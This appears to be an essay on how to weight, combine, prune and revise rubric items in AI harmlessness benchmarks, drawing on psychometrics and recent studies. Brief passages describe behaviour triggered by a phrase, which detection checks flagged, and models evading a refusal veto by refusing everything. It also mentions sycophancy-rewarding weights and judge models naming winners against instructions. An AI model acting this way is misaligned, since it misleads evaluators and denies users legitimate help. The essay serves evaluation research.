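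In a reflective model, each item gives its own estimate of the latent variable η, which is its score divided by its loading, xᵢ/λᵢ. If every item has a variance of 1, the error variance of this estimate is (1 − λᵢ²)/λᵢ². The most accurate way to combine estimates with independent errors is to weight each one by the inverse of its error variance. The weight on the score xᵢ is then proportional to

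λᵢ/(1 − λᵢ²)

An item with a loading of 0.9 gets about seven times the weight of an item with a loading of 0.5. Participants in a consultation don't choose these weights, because the weights depend on how accurately each item measures the trait, which a vote can't determine.

Discrimination plays the same role for items that an AI model either passes or fails. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether all items in a safety benchmark could have the same discrimination, which would justify simply counting passes. They rejected this for all eight benchmarks, and discriminations within a benchmark differed by a factor of about ten. But such estimates can be unstable. When they split their set of AI models in half and estimated discrimination separately in each half, the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. Pulling extreme estimates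 toward typical values raised this to 68%.

Researchers can estimate a composite's weights from an outcome. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them in experiments. Three language models scored responses on these items and also ranked the responses using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. The researchers could see this and replace the reward with a penalty, and the models they trained with the new weights were less influenced by whether a user claimed to like or dislike a poem. But to make this correction, they had to know already that sycophancy was bad. They acknowledge that their method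 can't determine whose priorities an AI model should follow.

The other option is to choose the weights directly. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, has the people who write its rubrics give each item a weight from −3 to +3. An item gets +3 if a response would be fundamentally flawed without it, and +1 if it is a nice detail. Experts may be well placed to judge the quality of an argument this way, but they have no special standing to decide how much privacy matters compared with fraud when the rubric is presented as representing what the public endorsed.

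If a rubric doesn't set weights, the model applying it may weigh the items itself. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models the exact item scores of two responses and told them not to name a winner if each response was better on some item. The models named one anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such pairs. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, that response always won on more items, as if all items had equal weights. In a similar test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol never named a winner when told not to. But when the instructions didn't explain how to handle conflicts, it named a winner in 44% of them, usually without stating its assumption.

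### Stated and effective weights

Suppose a committee gives each of the five harmlessness items a stated weight of one point. An item's *effective weight* is its influence on differences in the total score, and one simple measure of it is the item's correlation with that total.

The covariance of an item with the total is the sum of the item's row in the correlation table. The sum is 2.1 for each refusal (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 + 0), −0.5 for the health question and 1 for privacy. The variance of the total is the sum of all five covariances, 6.8, so its standard deviation is about 2.61. Dividing each covariance by 2.61 gives correlations with the total of 0.81 for each refusal, −0.19 for the health question and 0.38 for privacy. AI models that answer the worried parent therefore tend to have slightly lower totals, even though the rubric awards a point for answering.

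An item's effective weight also depends on its variance. An item that 98% of AI models pass has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.5 for an item that half of them pass, so it does much less to separate the models. To correct for this, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) rescales harm reduction, cost and public ratings to a standard deviation of 1 before combining them with equal weights. But rescaling doesn't change the correlations, which also affect the effective weights. The five harmlessness items have equal variances, and their effective weights still differ widely. Rankings of countries and universities have the same problem because they also add up correlated parts.

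An evaluator could make all five correlations equal by setting the stated weights to 0.81 for each refusal, 2.22 for the health question and 1 for privacy. Leaving the parent without an answer would then lower an AI model's score almost three times as much as helping the poisoner. But a participant who said that all five behaviors matter equally probably meant that each failure should lower the score by the same amount, which equal stated weights achieve. The adjusted weights would also change whenever developers released AI models with a different pattern of behavior, even if the public's wishes stayed the same.

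If a standard is publicly endorsed, it seems better to keep its stated weights and report the effective weights beside them. When the two differ greatly, users of the rubric can see which behaviors its ranking mostly reflects.

### Three ways to score the rubric

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. One-factor weights follow the reflective formula, using the loadings of 0.89, −0.56 and 0 on the caution factor. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes whitened weights for rubrics, which reduce the influence of items that correlate positively with others. The weights are Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is the items' covariance matrix and 1 is a list of equal weights. Applying them is equivalent to converting the items into uncorrelated scores with equal variances and adding those scores. For two items that correlate at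 r, each weight is 1/√(1 + r), which is 0.75 if r is 0.8 and 1.41 if r is −0.5.

| | Equal weights | One-factor weights | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each refusal | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Weight of health question | 1 | −0.18 | 1.60 |
| Weight of privacy | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total's correlation with each refusal | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Total's correlation with health question | −0.19 | −0.58 | 0.15 |
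| Total's correlation with privacy | 0.38 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Total's correlation with expert rating | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Total's correlation with few complaints | 0.04 | −0.35 | 0.27 |

One-factor weights estimate caution, so they penalize an AI model for answering the parent and ignore privacy, which contradicts the rubric.

Suppose AI model X is one standard deviation above average on all three refusals, one below average on the health question, and average on privacy. Model Y is average on the refusals and one standard deviation above average on the other two items. With equal weights, they tie at 2 points. With one-factor weights, X leads 3.18 to −0.18, and with whitened weights, Y leads 2.60 to 0.91.

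Whitening makes answering the parent's health question count for almost twice as much as refusing to help a poisoner. The weight is high because, in this set of AI models, answering the parent correlates negatively with refusing dangerous requests, not because anyone decided it should be high.

### Items as noisy votes

Shen and colleagues derived whitened weights for a different task, choosing the better of two responses to a prompt. A language model writes a list of yes-or-no items, a judge checks each response against them, and the response with the higher weighted total wins.

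They assume that each pair has one true preference, Y, which is +1 if the first response is better and −1 if the second is. The verdict of item k is

Ŷₖ = μₖY + Zₖ

Here μₖ is the item's "edge", or how strongly its verdict tends toward the truth, and Zₖ is noise. Every edge has to be positive, and the noise of different items may correlate, though not perfectly. They show that the probability of choosing the wrong response has an upper bound:

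P(wrong) ≤ exp(−M²/(2V))

M is the weighted sum of the edges, and V is the variance of the weighted noise. More informative items increase M, which lowers the bound. Items whose errors tend to coincide increase V, which raises the bound.

If all m items have the same weight, the same edge μ and the same noise variance σ², and their noise correlates at ρ, the bound becomes

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−mμ²/(2σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)))

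Suppose μ²/σ² is 0.1. With 20 items and independent noise, the bound on the error rate is 0.37. If the noise has a correlation of 0.2 between items, the bound is 0.81, and adding more items can't bring it below 0.78. The actual error rate may be much lower than the bound, but the formula shows why asking nearly the same question again helps so little.

The best weights depend on the edges, and estimating those requires pairs whose true preference is known. To avoid needing these labels, Shen and colleagues assume that, once whitening has removed the correlations, there is no reason to expect one item to have a larger edge than another. Equal weights are then the safest choice in the whitened space, and converting them back to the original space gives Σ^(−1/2)·1.

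This is a reflective model. The equation for Ŷₖ has the same form as xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, with the true preference as the latent variable, except that the errors may correlate. The model suits a benchmark such as JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, but not a composite, because the five items don't measure a single underlying harmlessness. Even if refusing fraud requests and refusing weapons requests always occurred together, the public could still want both, and the bound would not justify giving each less weight.

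The method can also underweight good items, even under the reflective model it assumes. Shen and colleagues estimate Σ from unlabeled scores, in which items can correlate because they share noise or because they all track the true preference. Whitening treats both as redundancy. Suppose two good items correlate at 0.64 only because both track the preference, while a third is almost pure noise and unrelated to them. The whitened weights are 0.78 for each good item and 1 for the bad one, whereas one-factor scoring would give the bad item almost no weight. This difference also explains why the two methods weight privacy so differently in the harmlessness example, although both start from a reflective model. Shen and colleagues filter out some bad items beforehand, which should reduce the problem.

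Their results are nevertheless good. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the correct or preferred response.

| Judge and benchmark | No rubric | Their rubric, equal weights | Their rubric, weights from a language model | Their rubric, whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6 | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
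| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4 | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9 | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

The largest gain is 17.7 percentage points, but 14.4 of those come from the rubric with equal weights. Whitening adds 2.5 to 3.7 points to equal weights, but only about 1 point to weights that a language model assigns. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so the 3.3 points that whitening adds for GPT-4o amount to about 12 pairs. The gains on PPE are more reliable because it has about 10,200 pairs, all with human preferences.

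### Importance, repetition and certainty

Whitening doesn't account for how important an item is. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why importance matters, using a question about the capital of France. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than a correct answer with neither.

A language model compares every pair of items twice, once in each order, and picks the more important one. If it picks item A over item B both times, A should have α times the weight of B, where α is a fixed number such as 2. Otherwise the two count as equal. The weights come from the principal eigenvector of the table of these ratios, a method that Saaty published in 1977. For example, if α is 2 and A is more important than B and C, which are equal, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the answers form a circle, with A above B, B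 above C and C above A, no weights can satisfy them. The method then gives each item a weight of one third and flags the inconsistency, and the language model can revise its answers.

Yang and colleagues compared this with whitening on six benchmarks, using the same items and verdicts. Whitening beat equal weights by 0.9 to 2.7 points, and the importance comparisons did so by 1.3 to 4.2 points. They chose α and the limit on inconsistency separately for each benchmark, which may have favored their own method. Their approach also does little on its own to correct for overlap. If a rubric contains three versions of one item and the language model rates each as important as a fourth item, the repeated behavior still gets three quarters of the weight.

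Both effects are small. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found no consistent benefit from whitening when they too kept the items and verdicts fixed. With importance scores from 1 to 5 as weights, two judges agreed with human preferences 73.20% and 73.00% of the time. Adding whitening changed this to 72.20% and 73.27%. This suggests that there is little left to gain once the items are good and the weights roughly reflect importance. It doesn't contradict the gains over equal weights, because their baseline already used importance scores.

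In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to write rubric items in five roles, such as user, educator and domain expert, and to give each item a weight from 1 to 3. They delete only exact duplicates because, they argue, when several roles independently ask for much the same thing, this can be a sign that it is important, and merging the items would weaken that signal. Using the five roles led to more accurate judgments than generating items five times without roles (55.1% against 45.1% on JudgeBench with a small model). This result supports using different perspectives, but it doesn't test whether repeated items deserve extra weight.

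The disagreement is easier to settle for a public consultation. If 600 of 1,000 participants independently ask for privacy, the repetition is evidence of how much people care about it. But if a rubric's author turns one request for safety into three refusal items, the repetition comes from the author's drafting. Repetition across five roles played by one language model is somewhere in between, because the roles share the same training. Correlated scores don't show that two items repeat each other. Scores for refusing weapons requests and refusing fraud requests can correlate at 0.8 across AI models even if different people asked for the two items, for different reasons.

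Another proposal is to weight items by how sure the judge is. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask the judge about each item in six paraphrases and give the item less weight if the answers vary. In their example, a curt reply to someone anxious about an interview beats a warm one by four items to three, because the judge wrongly credits the curt reply with an empathetic tone. Giving tone less weight would reduce the effect of that mistake. In a composite, though, weighting by certainty lets the judge's weaknesses change the standard, and the same item may count more in one response than in another. It would be better to improve the judge or have people check the uncertain cases.

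### Sums, minimum rules and vetoes

The weights discussed so far are all used in sums, so a high score on one item can offset a low score on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and warns that a response can make up for missing a critical item by satisfying easier ones. Larger weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. For example, *MoReBench* assigns −3 to errors that make a response actively harmful or deeply unethical. If a scorer simply adds up the weights, satisfying one +3 item cancels the penalty for such an error.

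Suppose two AI models behave as asked in these shares of test prompts:

| AI model | Weapons | Fraud | Poisoning | Health question | Privacy | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

Model A has the higher average, although it helps with four out of five poisoning requests. Model B scores higher under a minimum rule, which takes the lowest item score as the total. Model B also scores higher, by 0.80 to 0, under a veto that sets the total to zero if any refusal score is below 0.5.

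The measurement model affects which rule makes sense. If one disposition caused all three refusals, model A's low score on poisoning would be surprising, and it might be reasonable to suspect faulty prompts and let the other scores outweigh it. If the items define a standard, the low score is a real failure to meet part of it, and perfect scores on fraud and weapons don't reduce the risk of the model helping with a poisoning.

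Several recent rubrics include vetoes. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for clinical advice, adds credits and subtracts penalties, but any critical safety error sets the score to zero. *CARE* (2026) does the same by multiplication:

veto score = weighted sum × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Each s is 1 if the response passes a mandatory item and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the product zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also gives zero to a response that only partly satisfies two essential items. Under the milder *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric for AI agents, breaking a non-negotiable rule brings a penalty score for that part of the rubric, but the other parts still contribute to the total.

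Vetoes make the judge's errors more damaging. If a judge wrongly fails good responses 5% of the time on each mandatory item, and its errors are independent, five such items will reduce the scores of 23% of good responses to zero, and 20 items will do so for 64%. When the score describes an AI model rather than a single response, the veto has to allow some rate of failure, because almost any model will fail at least once in a million requests. And if only the items that require a refusal carry a veto, a model can avoid the veto by refusing everything, including questions it should answer, such as the parent's.

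A compromise is to withhold a verdict in serious conflicts. Pan, Xia and colleagues tried this on data in which people had compared responses on four criteria, one of which was trust, ethics and safety. They named a winner only if it won under every set of weights in a permitted range. Safety could have a weight of up to 0.55, and no other criterion could exceed 0.40. They found no winner in any of the 238 cases where one response was better on three criteria but worse on safety. An evaluator could send such cases to people.

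### Asking the public for weights

The first decision is whom to ask. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the City of Amsterdam chose what to evaluate in language models for government use. An advisory board of city staff, including project managers, policymakers and a diversity officer, identified the values, and a survey of chatbot users gave another view of the priorities. This is reasonable for a tool that civil servants use, but weights set this way wouldn't represent the public. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes that seven groups, among them affected communities, technical experts and industry, each submit a set of weights. Its formula for combining them accounts for each group's expertise and impact, so someone still has to decide how much those count.

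Rating scales are the easiest way to ask people how much each item matters. Amsterdam's framework reports priorities from 1 to 5, and the participants in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* rated policy statements from 1 to 7 for agreement and as low, medium or high in priority. But a rating of 4 for privacy and 2 for fraud doesn't mean one privacy failure is as bad as two fraud failures. OpenAI's ratings from −10 to 10 also don't show how much of one item people would give up for another.

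Questions about trade-offs measure weights more directly. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) distinguishes asking people which measures of fairness they prefer from inferring this from their choices between AI models or outcomes. For the harmlessness rubric, an evaluator could describe one AI model that leaks private data in 10% of tests and another that fails to answer harmless health questions in 20%. A participant who finds them equally bad, other things being equal, gives protecting privacy twice the weight of answering harmless health questions.

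A few such choices don't determine weights precisely. Pan, Xia and colleagues inferred ranges of weights for 80 people from up to four of each person's past choices between responses. For two people, no weights could fit their choices. For the others, the ranges allowed 110 more comparisons to be predicted, but 15.1% of the new predictions with a clear answer were wrong. The error rate was 0.7% when one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

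The same study found that people disagreed about how helpful, truthful or harmless each response was, which was a bigger problem than the weights. When the researchers predicted a person's overall preference from other people's scores for the same responses instead of the person's own, the error rate rose from 0.6% to 28.8%, even though the rule for combining the scores was unchanged. No choice of weights can correct these disagreements, and a consultation only about weights would miss them, so participants should also score some example responses.

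People could make Saaty's comparisons instead of a language model. Five items need only 10 comparisons, but 50 need 1,225, so it would be better to have people compare broad parts of the rubric and divide the points within each part afterward. Participants would also need to understand what each part covers. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), which developed rubrics with three communities, discusses the tension between this kind of close participation and scale. To manage that tension, small groups could work out the questions and a larger, representative sample could answer them.

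Participants should also be able to demand a veto on an item, because no set of weights in a sum can express the judgment that nothing makes up for helping a poisoner. An evaluator could ask participants whether any improvement on the other items would make a given failure rate acceptable. If they widely agree that none would, the evaluator could treat that as support for a veto.

Averaging people's weights can hide a disagreement. If half the participants give privacy a weight of 0.4 and the health question 0.1, and the other half do the reverse, the average is 0.25 for each, which nobody chose. The evaluator could instead calculate each AI model's total score under both sets of weights. If the same model scores highest under both, the disagreement doesn't affect which model comes first. Otherwise, the evaluator should report that the winner depends on the weights.

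Finally, participants should see how their weights affect the ranking. Suppose they want refusals, the health question and privacy to count for a third each, with the three refusals sharing their third equally. In the invented data, the total would correlate at 0.27 with each refusal, 0.37 with the health question and 0.73 with privacy. Privacy would dominate the ranking because AI models that do well on refusals tend to lose points on the health question. Some participants might accept this, since they chose how many points a model should lose for each failure. Others might want refusals to have more influence on which AI model comes first, and could change their weights before anyone publishes a score.

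## Dropping, adding and replacing rubric items

Removing an item from a rubric is the same as giving it a weight of zero. How much the removal matters depends on the measurement model, even when it seems routine because the item may be expensive to run, every AI model may pass it, or its scores may not correlate with those of the other items.

Muñoz describes reflective items as a sample of the ways to represent a construct, while formative items have to cover all of it. Thousands of prompts could test whether an AI model protects private data, and any fifty would estimate much the same tendency. With the earlier mean correlation of 0.1, removing one of the fifty barely changes the reliability of about 0.85, and removing 25 lowers it to 0.74. The estimate gets noisier, but it is still an estimate of the same tendency. Replacing a prompt about medical records with one about passwords also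 keeps the tendency the same, and the precision doesn't change if the new prompt has a similar loading.

The five harmlessness items, by contrast, are the protections that people endorsed. Dropping the privacy item may leave the scores as precise as before, but they would measure harmlessness against a different standard.

### How a deletion can reverse a ranking

Suppose two AI models are scored on the five items in standard deviations from the average. Model A scores (1, 1, 1, −1, −1), so it is above average at refusing dangerous requests and below average at answering the health question and protecting private data. Model B scores (0, 0, 0, 1, 1).

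| Items kept | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 2 |
| All except one refusal | 0 | 2 |
| All except the health question | 2 | 1 |
| All except privacy | 2 | 1 |
| Three refusals only | 3 | 0 |

B leads 2 to 1 with all five items, but A leads 3 to 0 without the last two, although neither AI model has changed. Deleting just one of those two puts A ahead. The refusal total is a good measure of how readily each model refuses dangerous requests, but it would be a mistake to keep calling it harmlessness.

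Such reversals can occur even when the old and new totals are highly correlated. In the invented data, the five-item total and the refusal total correlate at 0.87, but if the scores are normally distributed, the two totals rank about one pair of AI models in six in opposite orders. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation might accept the shorter rubric as an adequate substitute.

### Deleting items that don't correlate with the rest

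A traditional way to select items is to correlate each one with the total of the others and delete those with low or negative correlations. In the invented data, this correlation is 0.58 for each refusal item, 0 for the privacy item and −0.51 for the health item. An evaluator who uses this method will delete the last two, see alpha rise, and rank A above B.

The method assumes a single latent variable. If there is one, an item that doesn't correlate with the rest is probably flawed. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, tested this on three benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. Earlier reviews had identified bad items, which had wrong answer keys, faulty grading, ambiguous wording or irrelevant content. When a bad item and a good item were picked at random, the bad one correlated less with the rest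 of the test 79% to 87% of the time. The paper's own statistic, which also captures increasing relationships that aren't linear, ranked the two correctly 86% to 91% of the time.

Such statistics can detect an answer key that marks a wrong answer as correct, because AI models that know the subject lose the point and the item correlates negatively with the others. The health question also correlates negatively with the others, but its key is correct. Hardy and colleagues warn that their statistic may flag too many items when a test covers several dimensions, and they recommend applying it within topics or subscales. An evaluator could therefore compare the fifty privacy prompts with one another, but not with the refusals. Hardy and colleagues also treat a flag only as a reason for someone to examine the item, because the statistic can't identify the fault.

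Selecting items by their correlation with an outside variable can go wrong in a similar way. For formative constructs, Muñoz recommends keeping indicators that correlate with an external measure of the whole construct. In the invented data, the health question correlates at −0.25 with the experts' rating of harmlessness, so an evaluator might drop it. But with the other items held equal, the experts rate AI models higher for answering the parent (regression weight +0.2). The correlation is negative only because models that answer the parent tend to refuse fewer dangerous requests. In any case, the public asked for this item, so it shouldn't need the experts' approval.

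### Short and adaptive tests

Evaluators can also select items by how much they reveal about an AI model's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this with the item's Fisher information:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

As before, a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability that an AI model with ability θ passes it. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of passing, but about 0.02 when the chance is 98%. The most informative items therefore have high discrimination and a difficulty close to the model's ability. An item that every model passes provides no information about how the models differ. Before fitting anything, the researchers removed 188 of their 5,255 items because they had no answers or every AI model got the same result on them.

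They then built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each factor. They chose the items using 75% of the AI models, checked the results on the other 25%, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The table compares their tests with random sets of 25 items. The error is the root mean squared difference between the estimated and full scores.

| Factor | Error, selected items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, selected items | Rank correlation, random items |
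|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Together, the tests use less than 2% of the items. The selection clearly helped for the first two factors but barely for the third. Even with a rank correlation of 0.94, roughly one pair of AI models in ten would be in the wrong order if scores are normally distributed. A test this short is therefore better for tracking large changes than for choosing between two similar models.

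In an adaptive test, the evaluator updates the estimate of the AI model's ability after every answer, then picks the item that gives the most information at that estimate. With about ten items chosen this way, the error in estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items, and the cost of running each benchmark fell by 97% to 99%. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks tested.

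These methods work well for the subscales of a two-level rubric but less well for a single short test that combines different dimensions. When the researchers spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

A short test can estimate the total score accurately and still miss a failure that people care about. Suppose 5% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests concern poisons, and an AI model refuses everything except those. It scores 95% on the full benchmark. A random sample of ten items will include no requests about poisons 60% of the time, and the model will then score 100%. The error is only five percentage points, but the evaluator has missed the model's one serious fault. An adaptive test chooses items by a rule instead of at random, but the rule doesn't require any about poisons.

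The fitted item response model offers a partial safeguard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also calculated how improbable each AI model's pattern of passes and failures was, given its estimated ability. This check flagged at least 80% of runs in which they had told a model to be especially cautious only on its weakest category of harm or only after a trigger phrase. It also flagged 10% of ordinary models. The check might likewise flag an AI model that fails only on poisons, although it used 196 items rather than ten.

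The researchers warn that a short test shows only that fewer items can reproduce a benchmark's score. It doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment, or that the same items will still be informative about future AI models. If the full benchmark leaves out privacy, even the best short version will too.

### Filters for automatically written rubrics

A language model can write far more rubric items than anyone needs, so developers have automated the selection. Shen and colleagues first give a language model a prompt with eight sample responses and have it write items for that prompt. If more than two of the responses satisfy an item, the language model breaks it down into narrower ones. On JudgeBench, breaking items down raised the average number per prompt from 7.4 to about 20. Two filters remove unwanted items during the process.

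The redundancy filter uses a language model to discard items that largely overlap with existing ones. This suits items that act as noisy votes on which response is better, but in a composite it could discard a required refusal that people asked for separately. Fu and colleagues add that using a language model to merge items introduces another judgment, which may be biased.

The misalignment filter discards items that favor responses from a weaker AI model, Llama 3 8B, over those from a stronger one, GPT-4o. This makes sense only if every good item points toward one true preference and the stronger model is usually closer to it, which is plausible for a coding problem. But if the weaker model refuses to help with fraud and the stronger one gives partial help, the filter will discard the item that rewards refusal. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer caution, brevity or certain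 refusals, and they recommend disabling the filter in such areas or exempting the affected criteria. Their ablation experiments varied the stopping rule and the source of the sample responses, so they don't show how much either filter contributed to the good results.

### A coverage constraint for safety

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an item response model to select items within a fixed budget. It adds one item at a time, favoring items informative about ability levels that the chosen items don't yet measure well. For financial decision-support tasks, 49 items chosen this way reached the target correlation with a reference ranking, while random selection needed 131.

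In this method, "coverage" means coverage of levels of ability, not of the parts of a value. The analysis assumes one dominant dimension. It gives no weight to items on which every AI system gets the same result, and it excludes items that more able systems pass less often. If it could keep only three items from the harmlessness rubric, it would choose the three refusals, because the privacy item's loading on caution is zero and the health question's is negative. Chen and colleagues note that the method can't recover dimensions missing from the pool of candidate items. In this example, it would also lose the dimensions measured by the privacy and health items, which were in the pool.

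They propose a different objective for safety-critical requests, where the main concern is a costly violation that passes undetected. The evaluator would choose the set of items G that minimizes

Σ ℓⱼ P(false passⱼ)

subject to a coverage constraint. The sum runs over the items in G, ℓⱼ is the loss from violation j, and P(false passⱼ) is the probability that the violation passes undetected. Without the constraint, the best choice would be an empty rubric, because the sum includes only the items in G. The constraint is therefore essential, but the proposal doesn't specify it. For a publicly endorsed value, it could require at least one item for every part that participants endorsed. The losses could also come from participants. Chen and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, because their benchmarks include no estimates of the losses.

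Suppose an evaluator can use only three items and wants them to cover refusals, harmless questions and privacy. Keeping one refusal, the health question and privacy gives a total that correlates at about 0.7 with the original, less than the 0.87 for the three refusals alone, because refusals now have a third of the points instead of three fifths. If the remaining refusal is worth three points, the correlation rises to 0.92, and models A and B again score 1 and 2. But this version can't detect an AI model that refuses to help build weapons but agrees to help a poisoner. If participants endorsed the three refusals separately, the constraint should require all of them.

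### A scale and an index from one pool of items

Diamantopoulos and Siguaw (2006), in *Formative Versus Reflective Indicators in Organizational Measure Development*, built two measures from a single pool of items about export coordination, or how well a company's export staff work with its other departments. They selected items for one measure with the usual procedure for a reflective scale and for the other with the procedure for a formative index. The measures differed in content, number of items and criterion validity, or how well each related to an outcome that it should predict. A single construct isn't enough to show how large such differences usually are, but some difference is to be expected, since a reflective scale needs items that correlate and a formative index doesn't.

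Selecting items for a scale and for an index can give very different results, as the harmlessness rubric shows. Selection for a scale keeps the three refusals. For an index, an evaluator might apply a limit of 3.3 on the variance inflation factor. The refusals slightly exceed this limit, so the evaluator drops one. The other two then have factors of 2.9 and stay. The index now consists of two refusals, the health question and privacy, and shares only the refusals with the scale. Model A leads by 3 to 0 on the scale, but model B leads by 2 to 0 on the index. Even the index omits a protection that people endorsed.

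Results also become hard to compare if researchers use each new dataset to choose which items to keep. *Formative vs. Reflective Measurement* (2008), a comment on research into people's confidence in using computers, warns that formative measurement can lead different studies to keep different indicators and so measure different concepts. A developer could likewise report better "harmlessness" every year while measuring something different each time. This is a good argument against using statistics to select a composite's items, but a weaker one against a composite whose items are fixed in advance by a public document.

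### A procedure for revising a rubric

Before changing a rubric, its author should record which part of the endorsed value each item covers and which statements from participants support it. The author can then ask whether each item is interchangeable with others. Removing one of fifty privacy prompts wouldn't change what the rubric measures, but removing the only remaining prompt about medical records might, if participants had specifically mentioned medical records.

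With that record, the author can identify items that should be deleted even from a composite. The simplest case is a duplicate. "Refuses to help poison someone" and "declines to give instructions for poisoning a person" are the same item in different words, so keeping both counts one failure twice. A person should decide this by reading the items, not by checking their correlation. If participants assigned points to both versions, the author should also ask them how many points the remaining item should get.

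Some items fall outside the definition of what the rubric is meant to measure. Shen and colleagues warn that repeatedly breaking items down can produce criteria that track stylistic quirks of the sample responses. For example, an item that rewards ending a refusal with an apology doesn't belong in a rubric about preventing harm unless participants asked for it.

Other items are impossible to score consistently. The obvious check is whether several judges agree, but requiring them to agree on every response is too strict. If K judges each make independent errors at a rate ε, the probability that they agree on an item for all M systems is

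((1 − ε)ᴷ + εᴷ)ᴹ

An earlier method with this rule kept about 26% of its items with three judges and ten systems. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if every item had the same error rate, it would keep about 6.5% with 20 systems and 0.4% with 40. The rule would therefore drop good items just because the evaluator had tested more systems.

They instead estimate how consistently judges can apply each item, using (1 + number of agreements)/(2 + number of responses), and keep items that reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, an item is kept if all judges agree on nine responses out of ten (0.83) but dropped if they agree on only eight (0.75). On a legal benchmark, this raised the judges' agreement with people from 0.604 to 0.743 (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance). However, an item's consistency score correlated at only 0.127 with agreement on that benchmark, so deleting a particular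 item could easily be a mistake. For a composite, it's better to rewrite an inconsistent item or have people score it. If neither works, the author can remove it from the total but should list the part of the value it covered as unmeasured.

When replacing an item, the author should score the same AI models on the old and new versions. In a reflective subscale, the new item needs a similar loading. In a composite, it has to cover the same part of the value, and a similar correlation with the total isn't enough. For example, an author who suspects that developers have trained on the painkiller question could replace it with a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The author should then look at every pair of AI models whose order changed and read the responses that caused the change. Including a model that refuses everything would help, because a replacement that accidentally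 rewards refusal would raise its score.

An item that every AI model passes adds the same amount to every total, so deleting it leaves the ranking unchanged, and a method that selects items by how much information they provide will always discard it. But the next model might fail it. The evaluator can move such items to a list of minimum requirements, test them on every new model, and report any failure separately from the total. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. With only ten passes, that limit rises to about 26%.

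Adding an item also changes a composite. A sixth item worth one point reduces each existing item's share from 20% to about 17%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise evaluators to test whether a new benchmark measures anything that the existing ones don't. This is a good way to avoid wasted effort within a subscale. For a composite, the reason to add an item is that participants asked for something no existing item covers, even if scores on the new item would closely follow the old ones.

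A missing item can be hard to notice because the rubric may look complete without it. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a user asks for the investment strategies and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written from a single perspective rewards listing and describing every company, yet a brief overview of a few famous companies passes. The rubric written from several perspectives adds that the response should acknowledge that covering every company is impractical and set a narrower scope.

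After any revision, the evaluator should score some AI models with both versions of the rubric and publish both totals. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a model's score rose because the model improved or because the items changed. Dropping the health question would raise model A's total from 1 to 2 without any change in its behavior.

If dropping an item would remove part of the value, the rubric's author should return to the people who endorsed that value. They may accept the loss, for example because testing that part is too expensive, but they need to know what they would be giving up. The author could show them the behavior of models A and B and explain that the shorter rubric would rank A higher. If they still think B respects their wishes better, the author should keep the item.
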